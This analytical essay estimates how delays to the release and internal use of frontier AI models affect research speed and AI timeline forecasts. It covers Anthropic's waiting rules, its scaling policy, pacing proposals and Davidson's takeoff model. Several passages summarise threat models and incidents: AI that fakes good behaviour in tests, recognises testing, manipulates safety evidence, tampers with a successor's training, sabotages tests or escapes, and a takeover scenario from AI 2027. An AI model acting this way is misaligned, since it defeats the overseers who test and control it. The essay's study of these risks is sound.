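A lab that delays a release voluntarily chooses who goes without the model, but in June 2026 the US government made that choice for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but Anthropic considered the bypass minor. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that Anthropic would begin restoring access the next day.

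Unlike an ordinary release delay, the order took a model away from some of the people who might have been using it for research. They could still use Anthropic's other models. If Mythos 5 made research 19% faster than the model before it, the earlier estimate for a typical new model, losing it for 18 days set the affected staff back about three days. Anthropic hasn't said how many of its researchers were affected.

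The hold on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was closer to a voluntary delay, though in practice OpenAI had less choice than "voluntary" suggests. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced on 26 June that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would initially get the model. The announcement mentions no limit on use by OpenAI's own staff. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* describes a voluntary scheme, set up by executive order that month, under which labs offer the government a new model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, Altman told staff that the government would approve customers one by one.

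### Money and chips

The table gives the likely direction of each indirect effect.

| Effect of late release | The lab's own research | Rivals' research | When it begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less revenue to buy computing power | Slower | Faster, if customers switch to them | Months or years later |
| Fewer chips needed to serve customers | Faster | No direct change | At once |
| Less feedback from users | Little change for AI research, slower for other skills | No direct change | With the next models |
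| No access for rivals | No direct change | Slower | At once |

Judging by Anthropic's revenue, a lab seems able to afford to hold back one model for a few months. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a compilation of unaudited press reports, puts the company's revenue at $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and its projection for the second at $10.9 billion. Anthropic therefore expected revenue to more than double in a quarter when it kept Mythos Preview off general sale throughout. Revenue might have grown even faster with the model on sale.

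Suppose that selling Mythos Preview would have added a fifth to the second quarter's revenue, or about $2.2 billion. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, so the lost sales would have covered less than two months of that contract. They would have covered only about 1% of Anthropic's total commitments for computing power, which AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* puts at more than $180 billion. Investors are eager to fund Anthropic, so it could probably borrow or raise that much without giving up any chips.

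A long delay would be harder to afford. Anthropic's projected operating profit for the quarter was only $559 million, and it warned investors that later quarters might not be profitable as payments for computing power came due. If it kept every new model off the market for a year, customers would have less reason to stay, and investors might question funding models that it wasn't selling.

In the meantime, the lab has more chips for research because it isn't using them to run the new model for customers. No lab has published how many. The nearest public figure is from OpenAI, which says it used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip, for automated attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $1.4 million, less than Anthropic's SpaceX contract costs per hour. Preparing safeguards for release therefore takes very little of a large lab's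 computing power, and a delay mostly just postpones that work.

Serving customers could take much more computing power. Suppose releasing Heron would move a tenth of the lab's research chips to customers. Delaying the release by 90 days would then save up to nine days of research, if chips are all that limits the work. The real saving is probably smaller, because many customers would switch to Heron from the lab's older model, freeing the chips that ran it.

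When a lab holds back a model, its researchers can immediately use the chips that would have served the model to the public. The lost revenue reduces the lab's computing power only later, when the lab would have spent the money. A short delay could therefore speed up the lab's own research slightly, while a long one would eventually slow it. Outsiders don't know how labs divide their chips, so they can't tell how long a delay must last before it slows research.

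### Users and rivals

Users find faults that testers miss. OpenAI used feedback from ChatGPT users to refine GPT-4, and it wanted GPT-5.6's preview users to report when the safeguards blocked legitimate work. A small group of partners can provide much of this feedback. For AI research, the most useful testers are probably the lab's own researchers, who already have the model. A lab that delays release therefore loses little that it needs to automate its own research, though it may lose a lot of information about other occupations.

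Holding back a model's public release slows rival labs more than the lab that built it. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, concedes that public release speeds up AI research, because other labs can use the new model in their own research or train their models on its outputs (distillation). Its author calls this plausibly the biggest downside of releasing a model, since it shortens timelines and reduces the leading lab's lead.

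The post doesn't estimate the size of the effect, but the formula for the time lost to a wait gives some idea. If a rival's own model already multiplies its research speed by 1.4 and Heron would raise that to 1.5, a 90-day delay in Heron's release sets the rival back six days. A smaller lab with a multiplier of 1.2 would lose 18 days. Neither figure includes distillation, which could matter more to a lab whose own models are far behind. The loss would be smaller if Heron refused to help customers with frontier AI research, a safeguard that the post says Anthropic has begun to attempt.

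Slowing rivals doesn't necessarily delay transformative AI. If the leading lab would get there first anyway, the weeks its rivals lose change which lab comes second and how far behind it is. Those weeks can affect when transformative AI arrives if a rival would otherwise have overtaken the leader, or if the leader builds on its rivals' published work.

NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) mentions critics who thought the Fable 5 shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. That could be true commercially, since the shutdown was costly for Anthropic, but it is less convincing as a claim about research. The order didn't stop Anthropic from developing its next models, and anyone learning from Fable 5's outputs also lost access to them.

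### The gap between the lab and the public

*Beware delaying public deployment* concedes that release speeds up research, but recommends against delaying release unless the lab also slows development and internal use. Otherwise the gap between the lab's AI and the public's widens, because only the lab's keeps improving.

His argument starts from how an AI might take over. A lab uses an AI for research, and that AI helps build a more capable successor, which the lab releases. If the successor is able and willing to take over, it does; if not, the lab puts it to work on research and the cycle repeats. Although the takeover would follow a release, the decisive mistake may come earlier, when the lab lets an AI with bad aims take charge of research, because the successor's aims depend on the AI that built it. Safety checks at release may come too late, since by then the successor may be able to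 fake good behaviour in tests, win the political argument over its own release, or escape.

In *AI 2027*, an AI called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, the company and the government are deferring to Agent-5. Its descendant doesn't kill off humanity until 2030, but a release check then would be more than two years too late.

The gap also leaves outsiders less able to respond. Governments and the public don't see what AI can do, safety researchers outside the lab have weaker models to study and work with, and power concentrates in the few organisations with the best systems. The post argues that a limited release to partners misses most of the benefits of a public one. Its author tentatively thinks Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview soon after training it.

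As with waits inside a lab, a release delay of fixed length matters more as research speeds up. At the present pace, a four-month delay leaves the public with AI that handles tasks half as long as the lab's own AI can handle. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubled every month, the same delay would leave a sixteenfold difference. Rival labs can narrow the gap by releasing comparable models, so the gap would be widest when one lab is far ahead or when all labs delay release.

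The main objection is that release puts dangerous abilities in more hands. The post accepts that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, probably reduces the danger in the short term. It finds the effect over the next one to five years unclear, because release also teaches people about the risks and gives more defenders access to the model. A lab could instead always keep its public releases behind the public frontier, giving selected defenders a head start. But that would be expensive, and society would be less prepared if someone else suddenly released a much better model. The author guesses that the benefits of release outweigh the harms, though he is far from confident. Without an estimate of how much release accelerates AI research, a reader who puts more weight on gaining time could reasonably disagree.

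He makes a stronger proposal in a footnote. Once a model can do nearly all of AI research, he would prefer that the lab release it publicly before using it for research. Any delay to release would then also delay internal use. If Heron's lab followed this rule, a 90-day delay to release would set its research back 12 days. He also thinks delaying release might be a useful first step towards delaying internal use or development, in which case the long-run effect on research could be larger than the direct effect of any one delay.

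### If AI has to learn on the job

So far the argument has assumed that a lab can build transformative AI without much help from the outside world. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts this. He debated the point in April 2025 with Ajeya Cotra, who works on preparing for advanced AI, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Narayanan claimed that AI often has to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want an unreliable system to practise on them. Mistakes also matter more in some jobs than in others, so an AI that writes a decent research report may still be a bad choice for booking a holiday.

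Cotra thinks that skills learned from code, games and internal use might transfer to other work. She worries that labs will sell just enough to stay in business while they put most of their effort into AI research. Once that research produces a much more flexible system, they could expand into the rest of the economy with little warning. Narayanan considers this unlikely because so much of the learning has to happen through deployment. He expects AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades.

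He said the best evidence to change his mind would be a real-world skill developed mostly in a lab, such as planning a wedding or drafting a good legal complaint after talking to the client. He would also take it seriously if AI systems inside the labs were running teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Anthropic's report that Claude leads about a quarter of its AI research is some evidence of this kind, but that work is supervised and in the field where labs have the most data.

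Reed (2026) makes a similar argument in *The Goodhart Singularity*. For most jobs, he says, the internet contains plenty of advice but very few records of people doing the work. Better learning methods can't make up for this missing data, and simulations can't supply it when it depends on how real customers react. An isolated lab would therefore optimise for its own tests. Even in coding, Reed notes, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems.

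Reed makes an exception for coding and some office work, where a lab can learn from using its own models. His argument is therefore compatible with rapid automation of AI research inside a lab, but he doubts that this would quickly produce an AI that can cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. His case rests partly on the lack of public evidence that RL teaches broad skills, and labs may have evidence they haven't published. But if he is right, models held back from the public miss much of what they need to learn, so late release does delay transformative AI.

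The length of that delay depends on whether the waits add up. Suppose a lab holds back each of five generations of models from the public for three months. If its research doesn't depend on public use, the lab keeps working on each successor during the wait, and the fifth model reaches the public only three months late. If the lab can't finish each model until the public has used the previous one, the waits add up, and the fifth model arrives 15 months late.

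The delay in this example is at most 15 months. Customers keep using the previous model while they wait, and partners may already have the new one, so the lab still collects some of the experience it needs. It could also gather data by running businesses itself, though Reed expects that to be slow and expensive. If Narayanan is right that the transformation will take decades, even a 15-month delay would be a small part of it.

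## Will the delays lengthen as models improve, or will competition keep them short?

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from its researchers for one day in February 2026. In November it adopted a 14-day wait for every new frontier model. But outside testers, who mostly see a model shortly before its release, have been getting less time. Soon after the Hugging Face incident, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some of them had only days to study a model, down from weeks.

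Better models can lengthen or shorten the delays. They are harder to test and can do more damage if the tests miss something, but a lab also loses more research for each day it waits to use them.

### Why review might take longer

A review takes at least as long as its longest task, because a lab can run many tests at once but can't split one long task between machines. Suppose the longest job that testers give Heron takes it 12 hours. If task length doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates, and models work no faster, the equivalent job will take four days after one year and 32 days after two. The increase will be smaller if models get faster or if testers start them halfway through a recorded job. But testers need some complete runs, because some failures only appear over long tasks. Shorter tests missed the failures of the long-horizon model that OpenAI withdrew from its staff.

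Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are also cheating more and learning to recognise when they are being tested. Testers then have to work out how a model would behave if it thought nobody was watching. They can add tests, like the version of Anthropic's audit that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends very high standards of evidence once AI can automate AI research, because the AI may have manipulated that evidence. Meeting such a standard could take a long time. But a longer test helps little if the model behaves well until it ends. A lab that concluded this might put its effort into monitoring and let its staff start using the model sooner.

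When existing tests become too easy for new models, somebody has to build harder ones. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built from serious, unpublished software flaws. Such flaws cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, so a test with fifty of them would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. A large lab could easily pay that, though a small testing company might not. A harder test causes no delay if it is ready before the model is. If a test unexpectedly proves too easy for a model, the lab has to wait for a new one or decide without it, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

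Sign-off is becoming more elaborate, at least in written policy. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approve each risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. Once a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research, outside experts must review the report if the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the risk. Anthropic asks these experts to comment within 30 days.

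These steps don't have to delay research now, but Anthropic says it may eventually require the outside review to finish before the board and the trust consider the report. If Anthropic also made internal use wait for approval from the board and the trust, a delay of about a month would be hard to avoid.

Stix and colleagues proposed more steps of this kind in 2025. They wanted labs to test a model for scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) before using it internally. They also recommended a board to oversee internal use, and a system card for selected staff and government agencies before that use begins.

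Mistakes inside a lab are also becoming more dangerous. Anthropic notes in its policy that an AI used widely within a lab could tamper with its successor's training, or with the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is one executive's guess, but a lab that believed anything close to it would have good reason to check its models for longer.

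### Why it might take less time

A 14-day wait for a typical new model sets Anthropic's research back by about two days, but the same wait for a model that tripled the speed of research would set it back by about nine. The pressure to shorten the wait should therefore be strongest for models that can do most of a researcher's job, which are also the models that most need testing.

AI can do much of the testing. Claude summarised about 1.5 million practice attempts for the Opus 5 review. A person spending five minutes on each would have needed around 60 working years to read them. The work that people still do limits how short a review can be. If AI could do eight days of a ten-day review, and did them ten times faster, the review would take 2.8 days. However fast the AI became, the review would take at least two days unless people handed over more of their work. They may be reluctant to if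 the AI doing the testing is closely related to the model it is testing.

Faster testing software doesn't help an outside tester who can't get enough access. Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to the model with a cap on usage, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. Chan attributes both the caps and the short testing periods to access being voluntary, which means testers have to stay on good terms with the labs.

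Labs can release models sooner, without testing them less, if they start testing during training. Some outside evaluators want this for safety reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. Amodei wants evaluators inside the labs to examine training methods as well as finished models. Evaluators who had followed a model for months might need only a few days with the final version. But later training can change the model, so some tests would still have to wait until the end.

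### When another day of testing is worth it

A lab might reasonably keep testing as long as another day of tests is worth more to it than a day of using the model. A day of testing is worth the reduction in the chance of a serious failure multiplied by what the failure would cost the lab. Suppose the first day of testing cuts that chance by one percentage point, a failure would cost $10 billion, and a day of use is worth $20 million. The first day of testing is worth $100 million, so the lab should wait.

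The table shows how many days the lab would wait if tests became less useful at two different rates.

| | Each day of tests half as useful as the last | Each day 10% less useful than the last |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 3 days | 16 days |
| Failure costs ten times as much | 6 days | 38 days |
| A day of use is worth ten times as much | 0 days | 0 days |
| Both | 3 days | 16 days |

These numbers are invented, but they suggest that higher stakes don't necessarily lengthen the wait. If failures and days of use both become ten times more important, the lab waits just as long as before. The wait does lengthen if testing keeps producing useful findings for longer. Quick automated tests probably find most of what they will find in the first day or two. Tests of long tasks and rare failures are more like the right-hand column, and labs will need more of them as models take on longer work.

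The lab's calculation also leaves out harm to everyone else. If most of the damage from a failure would fall on other companies, the lab will stop testing earlier than those companies would like.

### If a rival doesn't wait

Suppose Heron's lab could start using an automated research worker on 1 March but waits *D* days. A rival is *L* days behind, and uses its own equivalent model as soon as it has one. Some lab will be using the capability on whichever date comes first, so the wait delays its first use by

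min(*D*, *L*)

If the rival is 49 days behind, a 14-day wait at Heron's lab delays first use by 14 days. A 90-day wait delays it by only 49 days, and the rival is then the only lab using such a model for 41 days. If the rival also waits, its wait is added to *L*, so a 14-day wait at the rival would mean that Heron's 90-day wait delays first use by 63 days. If there are several rivals, the one that would start first limits the delay.

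A delay of a few days at the leading lab delays transformative AI by the same few days, unless a rival has almost caught up. A delay of several months has its full effect only if the lab is several months ahead or its rivals wait too.

Repeated waits use up a lead gradually. By the earlier estimate, four 14-day waits a year would set Anthropic's research back about nine days a year, so losing a 49-day lead would take more than five years. Four 60-day waits would set it back about 38 days a year, using up the lead in about 15 months. Both estimates assume that new models keep speeding up research by the same modest amount. If each model brought a bigger improvement, the lead would disappear sooner.

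The rule can also understate the effect of a wait. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If rivals learn from the leader or work harder to catch up, they may slow down when it does. But a rival that saw the leader waiting might cut its own tests short to take the lead.

### How far ahead is the leading lab?

Epoch AI found that the top place on its Epoch Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and that the median stay at the top was seven weeks. If the leading lab were also usually seven weeks ahead of its closest rival, waiting longer than that would not further delay the first use of AI that capable, provided the rival didn't wait too.

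But time at the top depends on when labs release their models, whereas the rule is about when their researchers can first use them. If the new leader's model is the first to match the old one, the lead in internal use is

*T* + *a* − *b*

where *T* is the time at the top, *a* is how long the old leader had its model before release, and *b* is how long the new leader had its own. Suppose Heron's lab has its model for 42 days before release, the rival has its model for 14 days, and the rival takes the top place after 49 days. The real lead was 77 days. If the rival had its model for 42 days and Heron's lab for only 14, the lead was 21 days. The two gaps cancel out only if both labs take equally long to release their models.

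A lab can also hold first place for months while a rival scores only slightly lower the whole time. The index combines many skills, so the lab with the best overall score may not have the best model for AI research. The median is also a poor guide to exceptional cases, and the first automated research worker might come from an unusually large jump, which could give its lab a longer lead than usual.

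Amodei thinks American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, which allows for somewhat longer leads. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his November essay, he also thinks those labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In September, the blogger Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that other labs would find it hard to catch Anthropic and OpenAI. Two months later, Google said its new Gemini 4 Neon ranked first on an index of coding agents. This is Google's own claim and covers only coding, but coding is a large part of AI research, so it is some reason to doubt that Anthropic and OpenAI are far ahead.

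### Anthropic's conditional promise to wait

Anthropic's safety framework once committed the company to pausing, regardless of what its rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says the commitment covered both development and deployment.

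Anthropic dropped this promise in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, the day Mythos Preview went into internal use. It cited a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't happened yet. An executive told TIME, in an interview cited in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

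The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

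The first commitment works much like the rule for rivals. Anthropic promises to wait only while waiting would keep the capability out of use everywhere, so the promise lapses once a rival has caught up. If leads last about seven weeks, Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that no competitor will catch up soon, so the commitment might never apply. The second applies only if every serious competitor is careful, so it doesn't cover what seems to be the most likely case, in which several labs have similar capabilities and at least one has weak safeguards.

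In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too. In version 3.4 of the policy, it says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This is not a promise, but the pretraining delay in November suggests that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes wait longer than the policy requires.

### Calls to slow down together

Labs that are afraid to slow down alone might do so together. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company said all the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The pretraining delay in November is some evidence against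 his view, though Anthropic kept doing other research.

Amodei made a more detailed proposal in September. He uses "pacing" to mean that labs keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators confirming this. In his plan, each lab would first give evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He warned that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

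Amodei argues that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

If one lab waits alone, its competitors limit how long it can delay the first use of transformative AI. If all American labs waited but Chinese labs 6 to 12 months behind them did not, the delay would be at most 6 to 12 months. That limit would be higher if the Chinese labs had fallen further behind by then, or lower if they had learned from American models and caught up.

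OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would give evaluators similar access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He said pacing had been a major topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also trains frontier models, endorsed Amodei's call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, which would delay only public access.

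Employees of AI companies backed pacing in an open letter. The letter can't bind their employers, but labs compete hard for staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. He says those companies usually become more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. A waiting period could spread this way without a formal agreement. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

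Governments were less enthusiastic. Alberto reported that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. Trump's opposition could hinder even a voluntary agreement if companies need government support to make one legally.

### What labs have done since September

Labs have done more to let outsiders observe their work than to slow it down together. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei says the voluntary White House accord on superintelligence encourages similar steps at other companies. thezvi thinks the labs deserve credit for letting evaluators in, but says the labs haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. That would be a problem for any agreement to wait, because a lab can't be sure that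 a rival is keeping a new model from its own researchers if evaluators can't see what those researchers are using.

The clearest change to internal use is Anthropic's 14-day rule. The Straits Times reported that Amodei thinks even a limited delay is enough to stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, much longer than his own company has adopted. Competition is a likely reason for the difference, since a 60-day wait could make Anthropic fall behind other American labs unless they all had to wait too.

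Google doesn't seem to have slowed its releases, even though Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had supported Amodei's proposal. Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 models released between mid-October and 18 November. It also quoted Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself. However, frequent releases don't show how long Google's researchers wait for a new model.

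In September, OpenAI stopped its most capable models for 11 days in response to an incident, not as part of an agreement. The 14-day rule dates only from 30 November, so rivals have had little time to copy it.

### How long would an automated research worker wait?

The three cases below concern the first model that can do the whole job of a human AI researcher. The last column assumes that a rival is 49 days behind and doesn't wait.

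| Internal-use delay | Conditions that would produce it | Delay to first use by any lab |
|---|---|---|
| Days (1 to 7) | Tests mostly finished during training; rivals close; no recent serious incident | 1 to 7 days |
| Weeks (2 to 8) | A fixed waiting period or outside review before internal use; tests of long tasks | 14 to 49 days |
| Several months (3 to 6) | A serious fault that the lab can't quickly fix, plus a long lead or rivals that also wait | 49 days, or more if the lead is longer or rivals wait too |

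The delay could easily be only days, even if nobody decided to be careless. The research worker may arrive through a series of snapshots, each slightly better than the last. Staff would already be using the previous snapshot, the latest would pass the same automated tests, and no single step would seem to need a long review. The lab might also believe that a rival was only weeks away. The closest precedent is the 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview.

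A delay of weeks requires a rule or review that the lab can't cut short just because the first results look good. Anthropic's 14-day rule is one example, provided it covers the last snapshots as well as the finished model. A 30-day outside review would be another if internal use had to wait for it. Tests of tasks that take the model a week or more would also cause a delay this long, especially if the lab found a fault in the first round and had to repeat them. Competition would put pressure on the lab to shorten the wait, but wouldn't make the wait pointless unless a rival was almost level with it.

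A delay of several months would probably require evidence that something was wrong, such as a model that sabotaged its own safety tests, or an escape like the ones at OpenAI. The halt that OpenAI's framework requires for a model at its Critical level could also last this long. But the leading lab would have to accept falling behind, unless it was months ahead or could confirm that its rivals were waiting. If it waited six months and a careless rival was seven weeks behind, the rival would be using a comparable model for more than four months before the leader started using its own.

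A delay of weeks seems most likely if Anthropic builds the first such model, because it already has a 14-day rule and says it may extend it. At a lab without a fixed wait, a delay of days seems more likely, unless a recent incident has made its leaders cautious. A delay of several months is the least likely for now, because it would require both a serious fault and either an unusually long lead or more cooperation than the labs have shown so far.

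## Do published forecasts already count the delay, and how far would it move them?

A wait of days, weeks or months should change a published forecast only if the forecaster hasn't already fully allowed for it. Forecasters rarely specify each delay they include, but several have mentioned this one, usually in a list of limitations or in answer to a question.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson gives the most detailed account in his report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He defines takeoff as starting when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and ending when it could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that automating the tasks would be profitable and that organisations could do it within a year if they prioritised it.

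Davidson's model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks, including research on algorithms and chips, which makes effective compute grow faster. His best guess is that automating all tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20% of them. In 10,000 simulations with varying inputs, the median takeoff was 2.9 years for tasks across the economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research.

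In slides for a talk, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, Davidson lists "no lag between developing and deploying AI" among the model's assumptions. In the report, he reasons that a lag would postpone the help that early systems give to research, so AGI would arrive later and takeoff would be slower. But he doesn't expect a large lag in AI research or chip production. Customers don't deal with those systems directly, so he expects fewer regulations and less backlash from people who distrust AI.

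The labs put holds on Mythos Preview and Astra because of what the models might do inside the labs' own systems, a concern that neither reason covers. Davidson's argument for a short lag therefore leaves out what has since become a main reason for keeping a model from a lab's own researchers.

His final estimates do include an allowance. Using his own judgment, he made takeoff about 30% longer to cover lags in putting AI to work on research, the time people need to move to new tasks, and work the model leaves out, such as gathering data. For research tasks, this adds about 15 months, though he doesn't say how much comes from each cause. He says the allowance covers "standard processes of testing and iterative deployment". It doesn't cover an unusually large effort to slow down, such as delaying deployment by more than six months for fear of a catastrophe.

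Davidson's final figures already allow for some delay, so adding a 14-day hold would count it twice. A halt of more than six months would need to be added, and a three-month hold after a serious fault falls between the two. The allowance is hard to see in his final medians, which are 3 years for the economy and 5 for research, because he also gave more weight to a sudden jump in ability, which shortens takeoff.

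Davidson's model also puts a rough upper limit on how much delays before use could lengthen takeoff. In its best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 5 years if AI automates work in research, chip design and the rest of the economy, and about 12 years if it never does. Keeping AI out of all that work for good would therefore lengthen takeoff by about seven years. Until progress becomes much faster, waiting a few weeks to use each new AI model would add only a small part of that.

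### What three forecasters assumed in 2023

In *AI Timelines* (2023), a written dialogue, three forecasters gave median estimates of the time until AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra said 13, and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI said 40. The moderator asked how much these estimates allowed for governments trying to slow AI down and for companies going slower because of the risks.

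Kokotajlo admitted he had assumed that governments and companies wouldn't slow AI development by more than a year. He mostly stood by this, though he hoped they would slow it by several years. He hadn't looked into the question because the people he usually argued with disagreed with him by decades. But a year is a large correction to a four-year median, and he didn't say how much of that delay his forecast already included.

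Cotra put such delays in a long tail of scenarios in which things are simply slow. In her view, any important technology attracts more interested parties as it grows, so companies worry more about bad publicity and governments regulate. She had this in mind more than a concerted effort to avoid catastrophe. A tail like this makes very late dates more likely but affects the median less.

Erdil agreed that regulation, cautious companies, poor coordination and a shortage of capital for huge training runs could all matter, but he put more weight on factors he might be missing. His 40-year estimate presumably already allows for surprises such as a new kind of safety review, so adding a few weeks for one would be false precision.

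### Counting the same delay twice

The three also disagreed about how to correct a forecast for optimism. Hofstadter's law is that a project always takes longer than expected, even after allowing for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo thought the other two applied it by multiplying their timelines, whereas he would add about three years. He argued that the correction belongs in forecasts that people make by imagining a series of steps, since they tend to underestimate how long the steps will take, but not in forecasts that extend a trend. For example, people don't halve the slope of Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to allow for bad planning.

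The same goes for safety testing. The labs behind the trend were already testing their models, so the trend includes whatever time that took. Only an increase in the delay should change the forecast. If Anthropic's wait before internal use goes from 1 day to 14, a forecaster should add the effect of 13 days. Those 13 days would set research back by about 2.1 days, based on the earlier estimate for a typical new model. With four such models a year from the end of 2026, the total would be about 12 days by mid-2028 and 29 days by mid-2030. The total would be higher if each new model sped up research more than models do today.

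It is harder to tell which delays a forecast made by judgment includes. Kokotajlo said he could easily see AGI arriving in 2025, but things take longer than he expects, so he doubled the time and made 2027 his median. Those two extra years were meant to cover bugs, late chips, slow management and presumably safety tests. Anyone who then added two months for the tests would be counting them twice. Survey answers are even harder to correct, because respondents usually give a year without listing the delays they assumed.

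If labs start holding finished models back from the public for longer, a trend based on release dates will seem to slow down even if research inside the labs hasn't. A forecaster who extended the slower trend and then added a release delay would count that delay twice.

### Forecasts that assume full speed

AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives forecasts "conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible". Taken literally, this excludes safety holds, pauses and any agreement to slow down, so a reader who wants actual dates has to add the delays these would cause.

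However, the data behind the forecasts come from labs that weren't going as fast as they could. AI Futures uses three methods to estimate when an automated coder, meaning AI that fully automates coding, will arrive. One method starts from time horizons and another from coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up coding. Throughout the period these measurements cover, the labs were testing their models and sometimes withholding them. The forecast therefore already includes the delay from ordinary testing, despite the condition, and the reader should add only the delay beyond that.

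The update also added retraining time, which Forethought studied, to the model. A safety review that runs during training doesn't lengthen this wait, but a hold that begins when training ends, like Anthropic's 14 days, does.

AI Futures also checked its scenario *AI 2027* against events and found that reality was moving at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes 13 to 17 months. The slower pace reflects everything that had slowed progress by the time of the check, including any safety delays. If the rest of the scenario is stretched by the same factor, adding safety delays of the same size would count them twice.

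### Adding the delay to the medians

In an update earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo, who now works on the AI Futures forecasts, moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland's median was mid-2030. Both dates are for when the automated coder first exists, so a wait that begins after that doesn't change them. Earlier waits push the dates back, by roughly the 12 or 29 days above if the first lab to build an automated coder has a 14-day rule.

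The last wait matters if the question is when a lab first uses the system. The table adds the delay in each of the previous section's three cases to Kokotajlo's median, taking mid-2028 as 1 July.

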